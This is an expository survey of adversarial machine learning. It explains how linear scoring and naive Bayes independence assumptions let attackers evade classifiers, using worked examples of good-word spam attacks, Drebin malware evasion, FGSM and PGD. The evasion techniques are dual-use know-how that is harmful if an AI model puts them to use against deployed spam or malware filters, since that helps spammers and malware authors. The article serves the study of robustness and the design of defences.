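# Linearity and feature-independence assumptions as sources of adversarial vulnerability

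## The two assumptions, and what an attacker does

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as an email to spam or legitimate mail, or a photograph to one of many kinds of object. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how classifiers fail when somebody deliberately tampers with their data. Much of the field concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier errs even though the true class has not changed. Why they exist is still in dispute, but one family of explanations points to simplifying assumptions. Many classifiers assume that a weighted sum of features can tell the classes apart (linearity), or that each feature gives evidence independently of the others (feature independence). On this view, either assumption makes the attacker's work easier. The concern is older than modern neural networks. *Wild Patterns*,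 a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could trick a linear spam filter.

### Linear classifiers and separable data

A feature is a number that describes the input, such as the grey level of one pixel, or a 1 if the word "prize" occurs in an email and a 0 if it does not. Given n features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), a linear classifier computes a score

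g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and picks the class by the sign of the score. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line for two features, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. If xᵢ rises by one, the score moves by wᵢ, whatever values the other features have. Most of what follows about attacks comes from that property.

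Linear separability is a property of the data, whereas using a linear model is an engineer's choice, and either can occur without the other. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1 and define a dataset as linearly separable when some w and b make y(w·x + b) positive for every example. An engineer can fit a linear classifier to data that no straight line divides, such as a disc of one class surrounded by a ring of the other, and accept the errors. Ng and Jordan point out in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that no linear method can do well when the classes are far from separable. An engineer can also train a deep network on data that a line would have divided perfectly.

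So when an attack succeeds against a linear classifier, the cause may lie in the data as well as the model. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that if the average inputs of the two classes lie close together, every linear classifier with a low error rate is fragile, whatever its weights.

### From independence to a weighted sum

Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, gives the example of thunder and rain. They tend to occur together, but if we already know whether there was lightning, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict thunder. The naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are conditionally independent given the class. For a spam filter, this would mean that spam emails containing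 "prize" are no more likely than other spam emails to contain "winner".

The assumption is hardly true of real email, but it is useful because it reduces what the filter has to learn. Mitchell counts 2(2ⁿ − 1) probabilities to describe n yes/no features in each of two classes without the assumption, and 2n with it. For 30 features, that is about 2.1 billion probabilities compared with 60.

The assumption also makes the classifier linear, at least for discrete features. Write S for spam and L for legitimate mail, and take the logarithm of the odds:

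log P(S | x) / P(L | x) = log P(x | S) P(S) / (P(x | L) P(L)), by Bayes' rule

= log P(S) / P(L) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | S) / P(xᵢ | L), by conditional independence

= b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, because each xᵢ is 0 or 1

The important step is the second line, where independence turns the probability of a whole email into a product over its features, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one log-ratio per feature. The third line holds because any function of a 0/1 variable is a constant plus a multiple of that variable. If feature i equals 1 in a share pᵢ of spam and a share qᵢ of legitimate mail, its weight is log (pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))). MIT's lecture notes *Discriminative vs Generative Classification* contain the full derivation. A feature with more than two values becomes one 0/1 indicator per value. Mitchell shows that the score stays linear for continuous features that follow bell curves,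 provided each feature has the same spread in both classes.

A linear classifier doesn't have to assume that features are independent, so an objection to independence isn't necessarily an objection to linearity. Logistic regression, for example, is linear because it computes a score w·x + b, which it passes through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. It fits all the weights together to the training labels, while naive Bayes sets each weight by counting one feature at a time, so the two methods treat redundant features differently. Suppose "prize" occurs in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, which gives it a naive Bayes weight of ln 16, or about 2.8. If we add a second feature that always equals the first, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, for a total weight of about 5.5, whereas logistic regression keeps the total near 2.8 because that fits the labels.

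### Why people simplify

There are strong reasons to use both simplifications when nobody is attacking. Ng and Jordan prove that the number of training examples naive Bayes needs to bring its parameters close to their final values grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Under mild further conditions, its error settles as quickly. Logistic regression needs on the order of as many examples as there are features, though its eventual error is at least as low. Every local optimum of its training problem is also a global one, so simple gradient methods reach the best weights. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) adds that linear classifiers take little memory and processing time, which suits phones, and that people can interpret their decisions by looking at the weights. The widely used SpamAssassin filter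 has a linear classifier at its core.

These arguments also assume, as ordinary learning theory does, that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) remark in *Robustness quantification* that practitioners often make this assumption tacitly. A spam filter's accuracy on last month's mail is a good guide to its accuracy on next month's if senders keep writing as before, but a spammer who has studied the filter will write differently.

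### Attacks, budgets and norms

An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. Making adversarial examples is one form of evasion. NIST, the US government's standards institute, counts evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks, along with poisoning, which corrupts the training data.

Demontis and colleagues treat the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and looks for the input with the lowest score g(x) within a set distance of x₀. They assume the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which is the worst case for the defender. The maximum distance is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and a norm measures the size of the change δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the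 L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The choice of norm reflects which kind of change the attacker wants to limit. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, so Demontis and colleagues use L1 for spam. An attacker altering an image may prefer to change every pixel slightly, which L2 or L-infinity fits better. A norm is only a proxy for the requirement that the true class stay the same, and a large enough ε allows changes that violate that requirement.

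For a linear classifier the attacker's problem has an exact answer. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, whatever x was. The largest shift available within the budget is

max w·δ = ε × (dual norm of w)

where the dual norm is, by definition, the largest value of w·δ when δ has norm at most 1. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual.

A classifier uses three features with weights w = (6, −3, 2) and constant b = −2.25. The input x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) scores 3 − 0.9 + 0.8 − 2.25 = 0.65, so the classifier puts it in the positive class. An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to push the score below zero.

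| Budget measured in | Best change to x | Dual norm of w | Largest shift | New score | Budget needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 1.1 | −0.45 | 0.059 |
| L2 | about (−0.086, +0.043, −0.029) | √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.093 |
| L1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | +0.05 | 0.108 |

Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that hurts the classifier, so all the weights contribute. Under L2, the attacker moves the input parallel to w. Under L1, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight, by the full ε; *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives the same rule with a gradient in place of w. The attack succeeds in the first two cases and narrowly fails in the third, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

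The last column is the score divided by the dual norm, which is the input's distance to the boundary. This ratio determines how easy the classifier is to fool on that input. Multiplying w and b by ten makes every shift ten times larger, but it also makes the scores ten times larger, so the classifier is no easier to fool. Faghri and colleagues use an older result from robust optimisation: on linearly separable data, the linear classifier that withstands the largest ε on the training set is the one with the smallest dual norm among those that score every example at least 1 on the correct side. They then show that the training algorithm affects robustness, even among linear classifiers that fit the data without error. On such data, with an exponential loss and small enough steps, ordinary gradient descent converges towards the linear classifier most robust to L2 attacks, while coordinate descent,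 which changes one weight at a time, converges towards the one most robust to L-infinity attacks.

### Attacking and training a network

The formula also makes it easy to train a linear classifier against attack. An attacker can lower an example's correct-side score by at most ε times the dual norm, so the trainer subtracts that amount and minimises the loss as usual. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) treats the result as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) relies on the same property for logistic regression under an L-infinity budget.

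A neural network offers no such shortcut, because the effect of a change depends on where it starts. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method. For an L-infinity budget each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ loss at xᵗ))

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and applies Π. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit.

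Adversarial training is training on inputs perturbed to fool the current model. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems, in which the inner one looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss and the outer one adjusts the network to minimise that maximum. Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner problem only approximately. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) calls it the most widely used method for solving that problem. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This makes it unlikely that gradient-based search is missing a much worse perturbation, but doesn't rule it out.

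Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures are upper limits, since a stronger attack can only lower them. They also depend on the budget, ε. Faghri and colleagues note that when ε is large enough, the best solution to the training problem is to ignore the input and always predict the most frequent class.

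### Three meanings of "linear"

People use the word for different things in this debate, and some of the disagreement comes from there.

A linear model has a score of the form w·x + b everywhere. The dual-norm formula is exact for it, at any distance.

A network can instead be locally linear in its input, meaning that near a given x its output is close to the linear prediction from the gradient at x. The formula then holds approximately, with the gradient replacing w, and a single step along the gradient's signs (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) is close to the best L-infinity attack. How close depends on the network and on ε. Mądry and colleagues found that larger perturbations aligned less well with the gradient at the original image, and some successful ones even pointed against it.

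The remaining sense of linearity concerns a network's internal activations, the list of numbers each layer produces. Researchers often assume that a feature such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so that a weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the feature is present. This can be true even if the activations are a highly nonlinear function of the pixels. If a network stores more features than the layer has dimensions (superposition), their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

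Biggio and Roli describe the vision system of the iCub robot, in which a deep network turns an image into internal features and a linear classifier sorts those features into 28 kinds of object. The classifier is linear in the features, but the system as a whole is not linear in the pixels. With a large enough perturbation, an attacked image had internal features indistinguishable from those of the target class, though to a person it did not look like a different object. Whether linearity is to blame for this depends on which stage is being considered.

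In the best-known explanation, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly in high dimension, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Defenders of boundary tilting reply that linearity is not enough, and that the vulnerability arises because decision boundaries lean close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Others attribute it to the data, which contain many patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A more recent proposal is that it comes from interference between overlapping features inside the network. These camps disagree about whether the number of input dimensions matters, how linear trained networks are, and whether a classifier built without either assumption would be harder to fool.

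## Spam and malware filters that add up evidence feature by feature

Security researchers were fooling spam filters a decade before adversarial images made the subject famous, and their explanation was simpler than most later ones. A filter that adds up evidence gives each word a fixed weight, whatever the rest of the message contains. A spammer who finds a word that lowers the spam score can therefore keep using it, and can add more such words if one isn't enough, without having to work out how they interact.

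*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) lists assumptions that attackers try to break, including practitioners' assumptions that data have certain weak statistical properties, are independent, and have a stationary (unchanging) distribution. The list doesn't specify whether "independence" refers to separate messages or to the features within one message, but one of the paper's case studies is SpamBayes, a filter that assumes independent features. SpamBayes scores each token (a word or similar string) by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. According to Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), it then combines the scores as if each token were an independent test.

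A filter can be wrong about independence, about stationarity, or about both, and the errors have different remedies. A small example separates them.

### Five innocent words

Suppose a naive Bayes filter gives a message log-odds of +6 for spam, or about 400 to 1, and passes any message that scores below zero. The spammer knows some words that are each four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each word has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so including it adds ln(1/4) = −1.386 to the score (ignoring the slight evidence that a word's absence carries). Four such words lower the score to +0.45, and the filter still blocks the message. Five lower it to 6 − 6.93 = −0.93, and the message passes.

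Now suppose that these five words always occur together because they come from the legal notice at the bottom of company emails. Seeing all five is then no more informative than seeing one, and the score should be 6 − 1.386 = +4.61. Naive Bayes has subtracted the same evidence five times. The 5.55 gap between the two scores comes from the independence assumption. The remaining 1.39 of the subtraction comes from additivity, since any additive filter that weighted the notice correctly would also subtract it.

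If the spammer instead picks five words from five unrelated subjects, the words may be independent given the class. If they are, naive Bayes counts no evidence twice, and −0.93 is the correct score for ordinary mail. The spam still passes, so the attack can work even when the independence assumption holds, although a false assumption gives the spammer more words to choose from.

Logistic regression corrects the double counting, as it did for the duplicated "prize" feature. With a penalty on the sum of squared weights, it splits one word's worth of evidence equally among the five words in the legal notice. Each gets about −0.28, for a total near −1.39 (slightly smaller in practice, because the penalty also shrinks the total). A spammer who pastes in the notice now gains 1.39 instead of 6.93, and would need five unrelated notices, or 25 words, to get the message through. But a spammer who has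 five unrelated words still needs only those five. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to find good words that don't usually appear together, which is probably not very hard in a filter with tens of thousands of words.

Double counting can also hurt the spammer. Suppose the original +6 came from four spam words worth 1.5 each, and that these also always occur together. Logistic regression would count them once and give the message +1.5, so two unrelated innocent words would be enough to pass. The spammer still needs five to pass naive Bayes, because it counts each spam word separately. The independence assumption makes scores too extreme in both directions, and it isn't obvious in advance which side benefits.

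All of these scores contain a further error. The words are evidence of legitimate mail only as long as spammers don't choose them for that reason. Once a spammer picks words to get past the filter, they are no longer evidence either way, and the right score is still +6. This error comes from the stationarity assumption, so even a perfect model of the correlations in last month's mail would produce it.

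### A game between the filter and the spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game and built a filter that takes the spammer's choice into account. The filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message is at least ten times its penalty for letting a spam message through. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word added, so it is worth adding at most 20 words.

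The spammer needs to find the set of changes that lowers the message's log-odds of being spam to the threshold or below with the least effort. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items that reach a required total value with the least total weight, and it is hard to solve exactly in general. But when every word takes the same effort to add, the spammer can start with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail and stop when the message passes. This works because the score is a sum. If a word's effect depended on the words already added, the ranking of the remaining words could change at every step.

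The data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With no attack and the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481. When each added word counted against the spammer according to its length, the filter missed 477. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

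The adapted filter starts from the fact that a message in the inbox may be a disguised version of another one. To find the probability of seeing message x′ if it is spam, it adds up the probabilities of all the original messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

When the attacker added words, this filter blocked no legitimate mail and missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than naive Bayes missed without an attack. It missed 164 when the attacker substituted synonyms.

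These results help to separate the two assumptions, because the probabilities inside the sum still come from naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues kept the false assumption of independence but recovered nearly all the lost performance after dropping stationarity, and with it the additive score. In the new filter, an innocent word no longer changes the score by a fixed amount, and a message can become more suspicious because it contains exactly the words that a spammer would have added.

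However, the filter in this experiment had exact information about the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer didn't know that the filter had adapted. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the version with added words never stabilized. Once spammers started using a good word, the retrained filter stopped counting it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped the word, so by the next round it counted as a sign of legitimate mail again.

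### How an attacker finds good words

Real spammers can't read the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The attacker in their model only needs to find a message that passes and serves the attacker's purpose almost as well as the best message that could pass, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

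They proved that this is feasible for linear classifiers. If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest-cost evasion with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost (the L1 case of the dual-norm formula), so the attacker just has to find that feature and measure how far to move it.

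Yes/no features, such as the presence of a word, are harder. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the general case. The attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every change is equally undesirable to the attacker. The proof relies on additivity. Suppose the attacker has a message that passes, and another passing message exists with fewer than half as many changes. Then at least one change in the shorter list must shift the score more than some two changes in the longer list combined. The attacker can swap those two for the one, and repeat until no such swap is left.

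Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model (equivalent in this setting to logistic regression), both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. An attacker drawing on a list of 23,000 English words had to change a median of 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression. More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the fewest changes possible, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. The median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression, which is a lot for one message, though the method was designed to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

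Lowd and Meek also looked for an attack that takes less effort. A good-word attack adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message, and the same list of words can be used in millions of messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the two researchers set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail and measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The table gives the best result for each kind of attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

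| What the attacker uses | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections of text, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Queries, taking the first good words found | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Queries, looking for the best words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with random words. Adding words that are merely common in English worked only when there were at least 845 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites these results as showing that adding random or common words is ineffective against naive Bayes. The attack that succeeded without querying the filter used words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam, which an attacker can find by comparing two public collections of text.

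### Naive Bayes and logistic regression under attack

When not under attack, the logistic regression filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could send queries could fool it much more easily. If the independence assumption were the main weakness of these filters, naive Bayes should have been easier to fool.

Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the size of the weights. To compare the filters, they rescaled each one so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On that scale, the most innocent word had a weight of −0.63 in logistic regression and −0.13 in naive Bayes, so adding the best single word brought the median message almost two thirds of the way to the threshold in logistic regression. Double counting of spam words may be part of the reason, since it would leave the median spam message further above the threshold in naive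 Bayes before rescaling, as in the example with four spam words. Lowd and Meek didn't test this or measure how strongly the added words were correlated, so their figures can't be used to separate the effect of independence from that of additivity.

Assuming independence can also make a filter easier to attack without queries. When Reuters news articles were the source of ordinary English, the attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against logistic regression. Someone who compares word frequencies in public text is roughly repeating the training of naive Bayes, whereas each word's weight in logistic regression depends on all the other words and is harder to guess. The result reversed with words from Usenet discussion groups, where the attacker needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression.

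In these experiments, dropping the independence assumption mostly made the weights harder to guess, but it also made them more useful to anyone who found them. The word counts describe Hotmail in 2004 and shouldn't be generalized to modern filters, but the reasons behind them apply to any detector with an additive score.

When Lowd and Meek retrained logistic regression with stronger regularisation (a tighter limit on the size of its weights), each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected that tightening the limit further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

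Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers added up to 100 good words to each message, naive Bayes let through 63% of the spam it had previously blocked if they used the first words they found, and 87% if they used the best ones. Logistic regression let through over 99% in both cases. The researchers then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, with good words inserted into the spam, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. This works only if the filter is retrained faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

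Retraining also lets an attacker insert messages into the training data. Nelson tested this attack on SpamBayes, using messages stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns each token's score from that token's own counts, so a single such message raises the spam score of every word in it. Adding about 100 of these messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. This attack is poisoning rather than evasion, but it also exploits the filter's separate handling of each word.

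Lowd and Meek didn't test support vector machines, the other popular linear method for text. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Like logistic regression, it models the boundary instead of counting each feature separately, so it might share the weakness. The best evidence comes from an Android malware experiment designed mainly to test a defence.

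### Spreading the weight

If a few large weights let an attacker fool a filter with few changes, an obvious remedy is to limit those weights. Suppose that no single change can move the score by more than c. A message that scores g above the threshold then needs at least g/c changes to get through. With g = 6, the attacker needs five words if c = 1.386, as in the example, and 20 if c = 0.3. The filter is still a weighted sum, but it now relies on many small pieces of evidence instead of a few large ones.

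Globerson and Roweis (2006) argued that classifiers in general shouldn't put too much weight on any single feature. They had failing sensors and changing data in mind as much as attackers. They considered regularisation, which already spreads the weight to some extent, too generic, so they used game theory to design a method suited to the particular task. Kolcz and Teo (2009) presented a similar idea at an email security conference in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. They keep the weights as even as possible so that an adversary has to change more features.

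In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) examined whether two standard ways of combining classifiers would spread weight more evenly across features. Bagging trains each copy of a classifier on a different random sample of the data, while the random subspace method trains each copy on a different random subset of the features. With either method, averaging linear copies produces another linear classifier. The random subspace method should even out the weights because some copies never see the strongest features and must rely on weaker ones. The researchers tested both methods on spam filtering and claimed only "some hints" that such combinations are useful against attackers.

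Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested the idea on Drebin, a malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin examines an Android app without running it and records which of a large number of text strings are present, including the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Each string is a 0/1 feature. A linear support vector machine adds up the weights of the strings present and flags the app if the total is zero or more. The researchers simulated attackers whose knowledge of the detector ranged from none to complete, including its weights.

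Demontis and colleagues report that the standard detector is vulnerable to carefully chosen changes, even when the attacker can make only a limited number of them. Support vector machines therefore share the weakness that Lowd and Meek found in logistic regression. The new training method reduced the damage from such attacks and made detection of unmodified malware only slightly worse. The retrained detector is still linear, so two additive detectors that do the same job can differ in how hard they are to fool, even though each change still brings the attacker a fixed amount closer to evading detection.

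Ordinary training tends to work against the defence of weighting features evenly. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) points out that a model has to be concise to avoid overfitting, and that a concise model often depends heavily on a few features, which attackers can then modify. Its example is a spam filter made of decision trees, which don't add up evidence, so this weakness isn't limited to additive models. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that a well-chosen regulariser can make a linear classifier much more secure, but that the right choice depends on the kind of attack, so even weights aren't always the best defence.

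### What attackers can change in practice

All these calculations assume that an attacker can change each feature independently, but real attackers have less freedom. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch, and a malware author has to keep the program working. Features may also depend on each other. On Android, some system functions only work if the app has a particular permission, so malware that sends text messages can't drop the permission to send them. An attack that seems to require only a few feature changes may therefore not correspond to any working program.

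The experiments contain some evidence for this objection. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, Dalvi's original filter caught 73 of 481 messages, compared with none when the spammer could choose words freely. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, by Li and Vorobeychik, later studied this kind of swap. In Lowd and Meek's query experiments, the attacker first had to find two messages that differed by one word and received opposite verdicts, and could search for them only by swapping words in the body of the email. The search failed in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against logistic regression, because other features, such as those taken from the message headers, had determined the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could probably get around this by adjusting the subject line or starting from other messages.

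An additive filter lets an attacker offset suspicious features by adding innocent ones, so being unable to remove features limits the attacker less than it might seem to. Biggio and Roli give the example of malware that carries extra code which never runs. The program behaves as before, but the detector counts the added code as evidence that it is benign. To prevent this, a defender would have to give little weight to features that are easy to add, even where they are informative about ordinary apps.

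A constraint on which features can appear together makes the independence assumption matter more. A filter that looked at words jointly could learn to treat five unrelated words at the end of an email as a sign of spam. Lowd and Meek expected spammers to respond by pasting in real paragraphs rich in good words. Words from a real paragraph are correlated, as the words of the legal notice were, and naive Bayes counts their shared evidence repeatedly. A filter that handled the correlations properly would count it about once. An attacker who can add any list of words can exploit additivity alone, but the more natural the added text has to be, the more of the damage comes from assuming independence.

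According to Biggio and Roli, spammers also began putting their text inside attached images in 2005, so filters that read only words had no evidence to add up. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images to stop the software from reading the text.

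## The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Spam filters add up evidence by design. Deep image classifiers pass the pixels through many nonlinear layers, so addition wasn't an obvious explanation when researchers found in 2013 that tiny changes could fool these networks too. The first explanation suggested was nonlinearity. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks fail for much the same reason as the filters: many small changes to the input add up.

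### Rare pockets of error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to trade off the size of the change against the loss for the wrong class. They report that this worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich, although the changes were almost invisible.

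This was puzzling because the networks did well on test images, yet almost every one of those images had a misclassified image very close to it. Adding random noise didn't expose these errors. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are spread so densely that one is close to any image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is practically never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

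Later accounts usually present this as a theory that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), for instance, list it under "high non-linearity" in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*. Szegedy and colleagues were more tentative. They called a network's output a highly nonlinear function of its input, but they offered the pockets only as a possible explanation and said they didn't understand how often adversarial examples occur. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later objected that the analogy doesn't explain how training would create the pockets.

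The 2013 results already contained evidence against explaining adversarial examples by scattered pockets of error. Three of the six MNIST models in the main comparison were linear (softmax regression), which means they computed one weighted sum per digit and picked the highest. The inputs that such a model assigns to a digit form a single convex region, so there can't be pockets of error scattered through it. Yet an average distortion of only 0.062 was enough to make the most accurate of the three misclassify every training image, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two ordinary networks. Penalising large weights very heavily raised the figure for a linear model to 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

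Szegedy and colleagues also enlarged some perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. Each network still misclassified every image that had been altered to fool it. If the adversarial examples had been in tiny pockets, the larger perturbations should often have moved the images out of those pockets.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with the precision of the data. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer when no pixel changes by more than the camera could record. They then show that a linear classifier can do exactly that. If η is the change to the input x, then

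w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

By the dual-norm formula, the largest shift within an L-infinity budget of ε comes from η = ε sign(w):

w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so it stays the same however many pixels there are, while the total effect grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute weight is m = 0.01 and the attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.007. Changing one input with the mean absolute weight moves the score by at most 0.00007, but changing all the inputs can lower it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the classifier is a logistic regression with a score of +5, it initially gives the right class a probability of 99.3%. After the attack, the score is about −5.5 and that probability is 0.4%. An ε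 of about 0.0033 would be enough to reach the decision boundary.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.027, assuming all the weights have equal magnitude. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. If the weights are normally distributed instead, the factor is about 310.

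This explains why small random changes rarely produce adversarial examples, the observation that led to the pocket hypothesis. Nearly all random directions are close to perpendicular to w, so small random changes almost never reach the inputs that a linear classifier gets wrong, even if those inputs fill half of the space.

Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the image is far stronger.

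Goodfellow and colleagues claim at this point only that a linear classifier with many inputs can be easy to fool, and their argument shows this without showing that every such classifier must be. A shift of 10.5 is large compared with a score of 5 but small compared with a score of 500, and Tanay and Griffin object that ordinary scores may also grow with n. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition: adversarial examples exist if the image lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, because a perturbation can then cross the classifier's boundary without changing what the image shows.

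### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave much like weighted sums of their inputs because designers build them from nearly linear units, which are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs a weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU in a network switches on or off, the network's scores are exactly linear in the pixels. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. LSTMs, which process sequences such as text, carry information forward largely by addition. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, but engineers tune them to stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve.

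If that is right, an attack derived for a linear model should also work on a network. Let J(x) be the loss for the correct class, and approximate it by a straight line around x:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x)

Only the second term depends on η, and it has the same form as w·η, so the best change is

η = ε sign(∇J(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one gradient, which the standard training algorithm (backpropagation) computes efficiently, whereas the 2013 attack required solving an optimisation problem for every image.

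For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the exact worst-case perturbation when no pixel may change by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with 1.6% error. The strongest attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7, and people can't see how the pattern relates to the difference between the digits. With ε = 0.25, this attack raised the error to 99%. Their other experiments gave similar results.

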